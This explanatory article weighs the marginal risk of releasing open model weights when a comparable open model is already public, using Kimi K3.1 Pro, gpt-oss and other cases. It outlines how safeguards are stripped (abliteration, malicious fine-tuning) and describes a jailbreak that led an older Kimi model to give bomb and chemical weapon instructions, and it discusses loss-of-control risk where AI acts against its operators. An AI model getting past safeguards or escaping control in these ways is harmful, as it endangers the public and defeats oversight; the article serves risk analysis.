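# Withholding model weights when a comparable open model is already public

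## Open weights, withholding and marginal risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. For each large model they finish, developers choose whether to publish the weights or keep them on their own servers and charge for access. Withholding is the decision not to publish the weights, temporarily or permanently.

By late 2026, a developer deciding whether to withhold a model's weights often has a comparable open model to consider. This is a model that the public can already download and that someone claims is about as capable in the ways that matter for harm. Many people conclude that one more release adds almost no risk. Critics respond that a long series of such releases can raise the risk a great deal, even if each adds almost none compared with the one before.

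Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, faced this choice in October 2026 with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the version for release solved 81%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores, but its reasoning is clear. It held its model to about the level of hacking skill that anyone could already download, and then published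 it.

### What publishing weights permits

A model's weights are the numbers, billions or trillions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. While a company withholds them, users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), and every request passes through machines the company controls. The company can refuse requests, tighten safeguards quickly and close accounts. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned accounts after finding uses of Claude that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This control has gaps, since a company must notice misuse before it can stop it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, write only that developers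 of closed models can restrict or block malicious users "in theory".

Someone who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used. They can also modify the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, gives it new skills or behaviours. Quantisation stores each number less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines, and pruning deletes parameters that contribute little. All of this is useful to honest users, but fine-tuning in particular also lets a user remove the safety behaviour the developer added.

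The safeguards of an open-weight model work only if users leave them in place. Mistral, a French developer, reports that its Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure is for the model as released, and users can make a model stop refusing requests of any kind with a standard technique called abliteration. CBS News searched for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found more than 8,000 models, though many may be variants of the same few. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He sells protection against such tampering, but the search results also suggest that abliterated versions are common.

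Mindgard also got past the safeguards of an older Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, without altering its weights. Mindgard's researcher tampered with the model's system instructions (the standing text that governs its replies) and convinced it that it was running in a test environment. Within a week the model was producing bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Attacks of this kind work on closed models too, but a company running its own service can spot the pattern and patch it for every user at once, whereas Moonshot cannot see or patch a copy on somebody else's computer.

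A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Kapoor and colleagues note that it can stop further downloads with the help of hosting sites, but existing copies remain, and their holders can share them through peer-to-peer networks. Limits on who may download work poorly for the same reason. Meta offered LLaMA 1 to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights were soon circulating in public. A developer that withholds weights can therefore still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication if people invent new methods of misuse.

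However, a downloadable model can still be hard to run. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes in their usual format and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy quantisation, far beyond a single consumer graphics card, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Most people who want to use a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company. Hosts know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Publishing the largest models therefore immediately ends the developer's control over organisations with their own server clusters, but hosts keep some control over everyone else.

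### Total risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Total risk is the whole risk from all available models and tools together. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline, and the baseline is the state of the world against which one compares the release. If R(B) stands for the total risk in a world that contains the set B of models and tools, the marginal risk of publishing a model m is

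R(B + m) − R(B)

The difference can be negative, because defenders also use published models. Its sign or size can also change with the choice of B, even if m stays the same.

The marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on the baseline. The model solved 81% of the tasks on the in-house hacking test, far more than the 33.3% solved by Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open-weight model, but slightly less than the 85.7% solved by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An estimate of the release's marginal risk is therefore of little use unless it names the baseline. Analysts distinguish fixed baselines, which stay the same as new models appear, from moving ones, which rise with each release.

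Hacking test scores also don't directly measure risk. The evidence that K3.1 Pro did not advance the open frontier is thin, because it comes from one test, which Moonshot designed and ran. The benchmark table that IT之家 published includes two other hacking tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but no DeepSeek score for either. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench and 20.7 on ExploitGym, compared with 54.4 and 15.0 for GLM-5.3, the only other open-weight model with a result.

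### The six-step framework

The marginal-risk approach to open models comes largely from a February 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, published when Llama 2 was a typical open-weight model. They define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapted their six-step method from threat modelling in computer security. The steps are easier to follow with one threat in mind, such as spear-phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails written for a particular victim.

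1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, describes how attackers would go about it, and states who they are and what resources they have. A lone fraudster and a state agency would send different emails.
2. Existing risk. The analyst estimates how much of the harm occurs without open models. Criminals were sending such emails long before language models existed.
3. Existing defences. Spam filters catch some of the emails, and the law punishes some of the senders.
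4. Evidence of marginal risk. With the existing risk and defences on the table, the analyst looks for what open models add. They may merely duplicate something, as when a model recites biology that is on Wikipedia. They may also make a new harm possible, such as intimate images of a specific person from a fine-tuned image model, or produce so much material that the police cannot keep up.
5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defences improve too, and open models can help to build them, for example as detectors of disinformation.
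6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how cheap it will become to run a model.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, which covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, spear-phishing, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. They found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show on its own that open models increased the risk.

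This finding is about missing evidence, which is equally poor support for the claim that open models add little risk. The paper does hold that the marginal risk is low in some cases, such as the use of models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. That judgement dates from early 2024, and the paper predicts that the risk will change as models and defences do. A jump from 33.3% to 81% between two successive models from one company is that kind of change, even on the company's own test. The 25 people who wrote the paper, in a personal capacity, included some from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

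In steps 2 and 3 of the framework, the analyst considers the risks and defences that exist *absent open foundation models*. The baseline is a world with web search, closed models and spam filters, and the analyst assesses open models as a class. A developer who compares a new release with an open model from last month is still estimating marginal risk, but against a different baseline. The paper allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and gives the example of comparing open release with release through an API. However, its results for seven kinds of misuse concern open models as a class, so they don't show what a second, similar release adds.

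### Open-weight models in late 2026

What counts as already available changes from month to month. These are some of the main releases up to the start of December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | about 120 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 29 October 2026 | 1 trillion |
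| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | about 1 trillion |

Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K3 files came to 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 104 billion of them at any one step. On the index Raschka (2026) uses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model on 3 December, and Ergo was the highest-scoring American one. Both trailed the best closed models by some months.

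Other open-weight families include the GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, such as the recent GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash. Xiaomi, Google and Meta also have open-weight models.

Mistral and Moonshot both offered hosted access to their models before releasing the weights. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its API on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. Mistral ran a public preview of Large 4 earlier in October, then trained it for three more weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). During such an interval, a company can still decide not to release the weights.

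Licences for open models differ mainly in their commercial terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Moonshot writes its own, and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called the K3 licence restrictive. Users may run, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro under two conditions, described in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition would deter a criminal, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that malicious users can easily ignore licence restrictions anyway.

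Releasing a model's weights does not by itself make it open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative's definition, the one usually used, also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied it. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because running and fine-tuning a model takes only the weights.

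Mistral released Large 4 into a crowded field of open-weight models. Its announcement gives Large 4 a score of 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, a test of finding, reproducing and patching software vulnerabilities. The same chart shows two open-weight models with higher scores, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Mistral also claimed the lead among open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 41%. Six days later the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public, and Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for it on that test. On the same test, the two companies report different scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 31% from Mistral and 42.3% from Moonshot.

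## The argument that a second release adds no risk

According to this argument, publishing a new model's weights adds almost no risk when an equivalent model is already available for anyone to download. The reasoning is that anyone who could do harm with the new model could do the same harm with the existing one, so withholding the new model protects nobody.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give one of the latest versions of this argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They call the net added risk of an open model "minimal" if it provides only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and at Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in the conclusion. They also concede that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

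The argument is older than today's open-weight models. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication, whether through independent discovery, other attackers, or somebody else's publication. They accept that the first two make a publication matter less, but they think researchers should disregard other people's publications and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is an objection to acting on the argument, and it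 leaves open whether the added risk is near zero.

### The premises

A simple model of misuse shows what the argument needs. Suppose that each would-be misuser picks the most capable model among those they know about and can run. Write c_i(S) for the capability of the model that person i picks, p_i(c) for that person's chance of success with help at level c, and H for the harm from one success. Then

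R(S) = H × Σ p_i(c_i(S))

where the sum runs over all would-be misusers. Publishing m changes this total only if m is better than the best model that somebody already had. If e is as capable as m, and everyone who could use m can already use e, no term in the sum changes and the marginal risk is exactly zero. The logic is sound, so the dispute is about whether the world meets the following conditions.

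1. Equal capability. The new model is no better than the old one at causing harm, including after a skilled outsider has modified it.
2. Awareness. The people who would misuse the new model already know about the old one.
3. Cheap switching. They can use the old model instead at little cost in money, time or skill.
4. No complementarity. Having both models gives a misuser nothing beyond what one of them gives.
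5. No growth with use. The harm doesn't rise with the number of people who use such models.
6. Persistence. The old model stays available.
7. No effect on later decisions. The release doesn't make other developers, or the same developer, more willing to publish the next model.

A second release leaves every term of the sum unchanged if the two models are equally capable, would-be misusers know about the first and can easily switch between them, and having both gives them no added ability. The argument also assumes that risk does not grow with use, because the formula counts deliberate misuse and ignores harm to ordinary users. Finally, R(S) describes a world that may look different a year later, so the argument assumes that the first model will remain available and that the second release will not affect later decisions.

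Some of these assumptions are easier to accept than others. General benchmark scores can't establish equal capability, and Tse and colleagues propose that developers measure the capabilities a well-resourced outsider could draw out of the weights by fine-tuning. Persistence is close to certain when e is an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about image generators in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, arguing that people will go on misusing the ones already released, whatever safeguards future models have. Persistence fails if e is available only through its developer's API, since the developer can patch it or shut it down. Effects on later decisions are hard to observe because they come about by changing what other companies regard as normal.

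### Awareness, switching and complementarity

In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined three of the conditions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. It covers safeguards in general, but publishing weights that a company could have withheld weakens them considerably.

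Tse and colleagues say that before a company lowers its safeguards because of another model, it has to establish that the other model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the other model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that the change would leave total risk about the same. When both models are open-weight, comparing their safeguards matters little, because users can strip the refusals from either one. The main exception is the removal of hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched after training. A filtered and an unfiltered model may therefore get the same general scores and still differ a lot in how much they help a misuser.

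Williams and colleagues list conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same after a second release, assuming the two models are equally capable.

| Condition | What has to be true | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know about the competitor's risky model | "Questionable" |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little friction | "Questionable" |
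| No complementarities | Using both models brings them no extra benefit | "Unlikely" |

They doubt that malicious users would know which model is most dangerous, because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. In their example, a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon uses a famous model instead of a more dangerous one that few people have heard of. If the company behind the famous model then lowers its safeguards, the terrorist is more likely to succeed, even though the more dangerous model was already available.

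How far this applies depends on the kind of harm. Moonshot and Mistral both published hacking scores for their own and rival models, so a criminal who wants the best open model for hacking can look it up. Developers rarely advertise how well a model helps with pathogens. Biological misuse also depends on how many people think of it. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that expected deaths depend heavily on the number of slightly competent bioterrorists, and that a few widely covered early incidents could increase that number. A widely reported release might have a similar effect, though nobody has measured this.

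Williams and colleagues think that switching costs are probably low in most cases. Models differ in how much computing power they need and how easily they fit into other software, so the costs of moving from a closed model to an open one can be fairly high. They should usually be lower between two open-weight models, though this depends on the person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) offers a scale on which "basic" actors only type prompts into existing interfaces, "intermediate" ones run models on their own equipment, "advanced" ones build tools and automated workflows around them, and "expert" ones alter the weights. Someone who already runs models may need only one download and perhaps more hardware to switch. A basic actor can use only the models that a website or app makes easy to use.

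However, basic actors don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do this and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such derivatives, which supports the no-added-risk argument because people who couldn't have modified older models themselves can easily use the modified versions.

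The argument that a second release adds no risk is weakest when the two models complement each other. Models with the same average score can have different strengths, and experiments with combined models have shown that a misuser can give each one the part of a task it does best. This is easier when switching between models takes little effort, so people who can readily substitute one model for the other are also well placed to use both.

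The three verdicts are the judgement of five researchers in a brief that has not been officially peer reviewed, and the researchers note that their list is not exhaustive. They show how each condition could fail, but they don't estimate how often it does or how much harm would follow. If only one would-be misuser in a thousand is unaware of the older model, the condition that they all know about it is false, but the argument is still nearly right.

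### A worked example of reach

Awareness and switching can greatly affect the risk, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 people would misuse a model if they could, that 60 of them can find and run the old model, and that 2% of those 60 succeed. The expected number of successes is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. If a developer then publishes an equally capable model that is better known or easier to run, and 75 people can now find and run at least one of the two, the expected number rises by 25% to 75 × 0.02 = 1.5.

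| Case | Who can use a model | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model only | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| New equal model, wider reach | 75 | 2% | 1.5 |
| New equal model, less skilled newcomers | 60, plus 15 newcomers | 2%, and 0.5% for newcomers | 1.275 |
| New model more capable, same reach | 60 | 2.5% | 1.5 |

In this example, wider reach does as much harm as a model improvement that raises everyone's chance of success from 2% to 2.5%. A developer who compares only capabilities would notice the improvement but miss the wider reach.

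The size of the rise depends on how skilled the 15 newcomers are. People who couldn't find or run the old model are probably less skilled than the other 60. If only 0.5% of the newcomers succeed, the total rises by about 6%, to 1.275. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who gain most from a publication because they are capable enough to apply its findings but not to discover them independently. The newcomers add a lot to the risk if they fall inside that zone, and very little if they fall below it.

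The old model's reach also grows over time, as people publish derivatives, write guides and buy better hardware. Suppose the table gives yearly rates and the old model would have reached 75 people after six months anyway. The new release then adds 0.15 expected successes in total, instead of 0.3 every year. If a release mainly speeds up what was about to happen, "almost no added risk" can be a fair description.

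A small percentage increase in risk can still be a large amount of harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a guess of about 100,000 expected deaths a year from open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs with biological weapons, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. The guess is relative to a world with no such open models and well-guarded closed ones, so it applies to a first release. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of people who can use such a model, a second release that increased that number by 1% would add about 1,000 expected deaths a year. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, and does not campaign against such releases because open models also help research on preventing AI systems from escaping human control.

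A release's benefits also depend on its reach. If attackers gain nothing from the new model because they already have the existing one, defenders who have the existing one gain nothing either. A developer who claims that a release would greatly benefit security research without adding misuse has to explain why the new model would reach more defenders than the existing one did, but no more attackers.

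### Accidents, structural harm and loss of control

Williams and colleagues treat harms without a malicious user separately. They define accident risks as harms from models behaving in unintended ways, such as bad health advice, help with a suicide attempt, or the worsening of a user's delusions. These risks grow with the number of people exposed. If u(x) is the number of people who use model x and r(x) is the yearly rate of harm per user, the yearly harm is

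Σ u(x) × r(x)

Publishing m adds a term to the sum, and the total stays level only if every user of m would otherwise have used an equally harmful model. The increase therefore depends on displacement, the extent to which a new release draws users away from an existing model. Suppose 10 million people use the old model, which harms one user in a million each year, and an equally harmful new model attracts 4 million users. If 3 million of them come from the old model, the total number of users rises to 11 million and the expected harm rises from 10 cases a year to 11. If all 4 million are new to such models, the expected harm rises to 14 cases a year.

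Tse and colleagues describe two ways in which open-weight models are especially prone to accidents. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour, and fixes for flaws found after release reach only those who choose to install them. Each additional base model that people build on creates more chances for both problems. However, Tse and colleagues also worry that many applications depend on a few base models, so one flaw could cause widespread failures at once. A second model of equal quality could reduce that concentration and so lower the risk of this kind of failure.

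Structural risks come from the way models change the institutions and incentives around them. Williams and colleagues think these risks might also increase with the number of risky models in use, but they don't work through an example.

They doubt the argument most for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, they write, two could double it. If the chances are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% for two models and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% for ten. Models trained in similar ways may share faults, and in that case the second adds less risk. Escaped models might also help one another, which would add more.

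The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* makes a similar point about a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. Other careless laboratories don't excuse it, since each one is a separate source of leaks. This comparison works well for accidents and loss of control, where each model can cause harm by itself, but less well for misuse, because a criminal who already has one suitable model may not need another. Williams and colleagues note that people do sometimes judge virus research by its marginal risk, which they consider relatively low when several laboratories already work with the same virus, but that such research is under strict regulatory oversight, unlike frontier AI.

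Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model openly increases this risk compared with offering the same model through an API. The 1% example concerns a second risky model, however its developer releases it. Both positions can be right, but neither includes an estimate of how much risk one more open-weight model adds.

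### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument that a second release adds no risk is strongest when the harm comes from a few skilled actors who already follow new releases. A state hacking unit or an established criminal group with its own servers knows about the older model, can run it and can remove its safeguards. The argument fits the largest models best because, as Tse and colleagues observe, their size concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Deep experts also need little help from any model, as Zhang points out, so the gap between two similar models matters less to them. For this group, the main remaining doubts are whether the models are equal and whether using both is better than using one.

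The argument is weaker for moderately skilled people, who are the focus of much of the concern about biological weapons. They could benefit from a model's help but may not know which model to choose or how to run it, so a second release can lead more of them to misuse a model even when the two models are identical.

The argument is weakest for harms that increase with ordinary use. Accidents are the clearest example, but so is some deliberate misuse, because many people commit it and most of them are unskilled. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of non-consensual intimate images compared with older tools such as Photoshop. Many of the image models ran on a phone or a laptop, and once somebody had fine-tuned one for the purpose, people with no expertise could use it easily. A second image model of the same quality adds less harm than the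 first did, but it still adds victims if it is easier to install or reaches people who had never tried the old one.

Hardly anyone has measured what a second release adds. Estimates of marginal risk are also hard to compare, which Zhang attributes to evaluators not specifying which misusers they have in mind. Two laboratories may seem to measure the same marginal risk while assuming different misusers, so each is "measuring a delta against a different zero". In the reach example, the answer falls from 25% to 6% if the 15 newcomers are less skilled. Zhang also reviewed the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026 and found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not described the misusers they worry about. Without such a description, outsiders cannot check whether those misusers already had the older model.

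## When two models count as comparable

The no-added-risk argument assumes that the new model is no better at causing harm than one people can already download. Whether that is true can depend on which version of each model one compares. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the published version of Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the version without the cuts to its training did better. If an outsider with the weights could train the missing skills back in, K3.1 Pro might become better at hacking than V4.1 Flash.

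People who call two models comparable may mean any of these things:

- **Headline parity.** The models get equal scores on well-known general benchmarks, such as exams in science, maths or coding.
- **Parity in a dangerous domain, as released.** They do equally well on tests of hacking or virology, say, in the state in which their developers published them.
- **Parity in worst-case capability.** They do equally well in that domain after a skilled outsider has modified each one to do its utmost.

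The no-added-risk argument depends on parity in worst-case capability. This kind of parity takes the most work to check because it requires a serious training effort on both models. Headline scores are readily available because developers publish them in every launch announcement.

### Equal general scores, unequal hacking scores

General test scores can be a poor guide to a model's dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three closed American models. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

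| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on flaws in Chrome) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

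GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 score within a point of each other on graduate science, but GLM-5.2 gets little more than half of Opus 4.8's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test. This is partly because the general tests have become too easy. Every model scores between 97% and 100% in maths, so those scores don't distinguish them. GLM-5.2 also trails outside hacking, scoring 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs from one language to another.

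A developer considering an open release needs to compare open models with each other, and these can differ too. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score one point apart in science and a point and a half apart in maths. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested them on a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, while V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model.

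Scores for models as released also mix ability with willingness. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking questions but none of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit. CAISI didn't test a version with its refusals removed, so CAISI's capability scores are for the model with its built-in safety training.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models look for flaws that let one user reach another user's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%, but Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. In this test, the choice of tools made a bigger difference than the choice between GLM-5.2 and the better Claude set-up. Two models that perform equally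 in a bare test may therefore differ once somebody has built good tools for one of them.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure worst-case capability before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models, including Google and Meta, had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is of little use once users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch.

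They first cut the model's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability. They then made one version for biology, with extra training in web browsing and laboratory questions, and another for hacking. They compared these with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help to make known biological threats.

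These are the results of the four internal biology tests for the modified gpt-oss.

| Test | Expert score | Against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80% | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | Within noise of all three | Worse |
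| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | Significantly better | Worse |

An existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss on three of the four tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browsing tool. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, without significantly advancing it.

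A one-point lead means little here. In the paper, a modified version of a near-final gpt-oss narrowly beats o3 on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used the final release version, and there o3 scores highest on the same test.

In hacking, the extra training achieved almost nothing. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as bad time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues also estimated what persistence could achieve. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, they model the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

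1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where α allows for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. On this model gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could afford that, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

In the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, and not with any other open-weight model, because they considered even the best released models to be well below the High level. Their study therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss was weak at hacking in August 2025, but it doesn't measure how much hacking ability gpt-oss added to what people could already download.

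### What the biology results were compared with

The set of comparable models grew while OpenAI was still testing. According to OpenAI, it at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio tested and gpt-oss beat by a few points. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. If gpt-oss had been ready a little earlier, the same scores would have looked more like an advance.

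OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with whichever open model did best on each test, and it notes that no single open model consistently outperformed the others. Suppose that open model A scores 60 on planning and 40 on troubleshooting, open model B scores 40 and 60, and a new model scores 60 on both. An existing model equals the new one on each test, but no existing model scores 60 on both. The new model adds nothing for a misuser who already uses A for planning and B for troubleshooting, but it helps one who would have used only A or only B.

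OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way, but it did about as well. OpenAI's filtering was weaker than in the studies Tse and colleagues cite, where models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering. A developer's statement that it filtered the data doesn't establish that its model is worse at biology than an unfiltered rival.

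The August 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ends by saying that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the later conference version, the researchers write that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The tests measured capability, so this conclusion about harm also depends on untested conditions, such as how many people who hadn't used the older models would use gpt-oss.

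### The uneven comparison

Wallace and colleagues tried to draw out the full capabilities of their own model but tested the other open-weight models largely as released. They used special prompts to get past refusals on the long-form questions, but they didn't maliciously fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that they were "underestimating their true worst-case capabilities".

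The direction of the resulting bias can be worked out. Let r(x) be the score of model x as released and w(x) its score after a skilled outsider has done the utmost with it. For a new model m and an existing model e, OpenAI measured roughly w(m) − r(e), but the difference that matters is w(m) − w(e). The measured difference is too large by

w(e) − r(e)

which can't be negative, because a misuser can always leave the model as it is. If m scores 55 after modification, and e scores 48 as released and 53 after modification, the measured lead is 7 points and the true lead is 2. The uneven comparison therefore exaggerated what gpt-oss added, and correcting it would strengthen the finding that it added little.

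OpenAI's own modification may also have fallen short of the true worst case. If it fell short by s points, the measured difference is too large by only w(e) − r(e) − s, and it is too small if s exceeds w(e) − r(e). Wallace and colleagues suggest that s might be above zero because their training data was small and included no examples of previously unknown software flaws, their tools were simple, and they did not add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Still, they expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss.

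In the study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browsing tool, both of which are easy to do with other models. SecureBio's DeepSeek model already had a browsing tool and still trailed by three to five points, although OpenAI notes some uncertainty about how well that tool worked. The bias in that comparison may therefore be modest.

Testing both models as released doesn't solve the problem. It measures r(m) − r(e), which leaves out how much modification would improve each model, so the result is off by the difference between those two gains. If the new model would gain more than the old one, the test makes the new model look safer than it is. This is a concern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot's version without the cuts scored 9.5 points higher than the one it published. An outsider may not be able to recover all 9.5 points, since the published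 model was never trained on the missing material. Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash doesn't account for how much either model could be improved.
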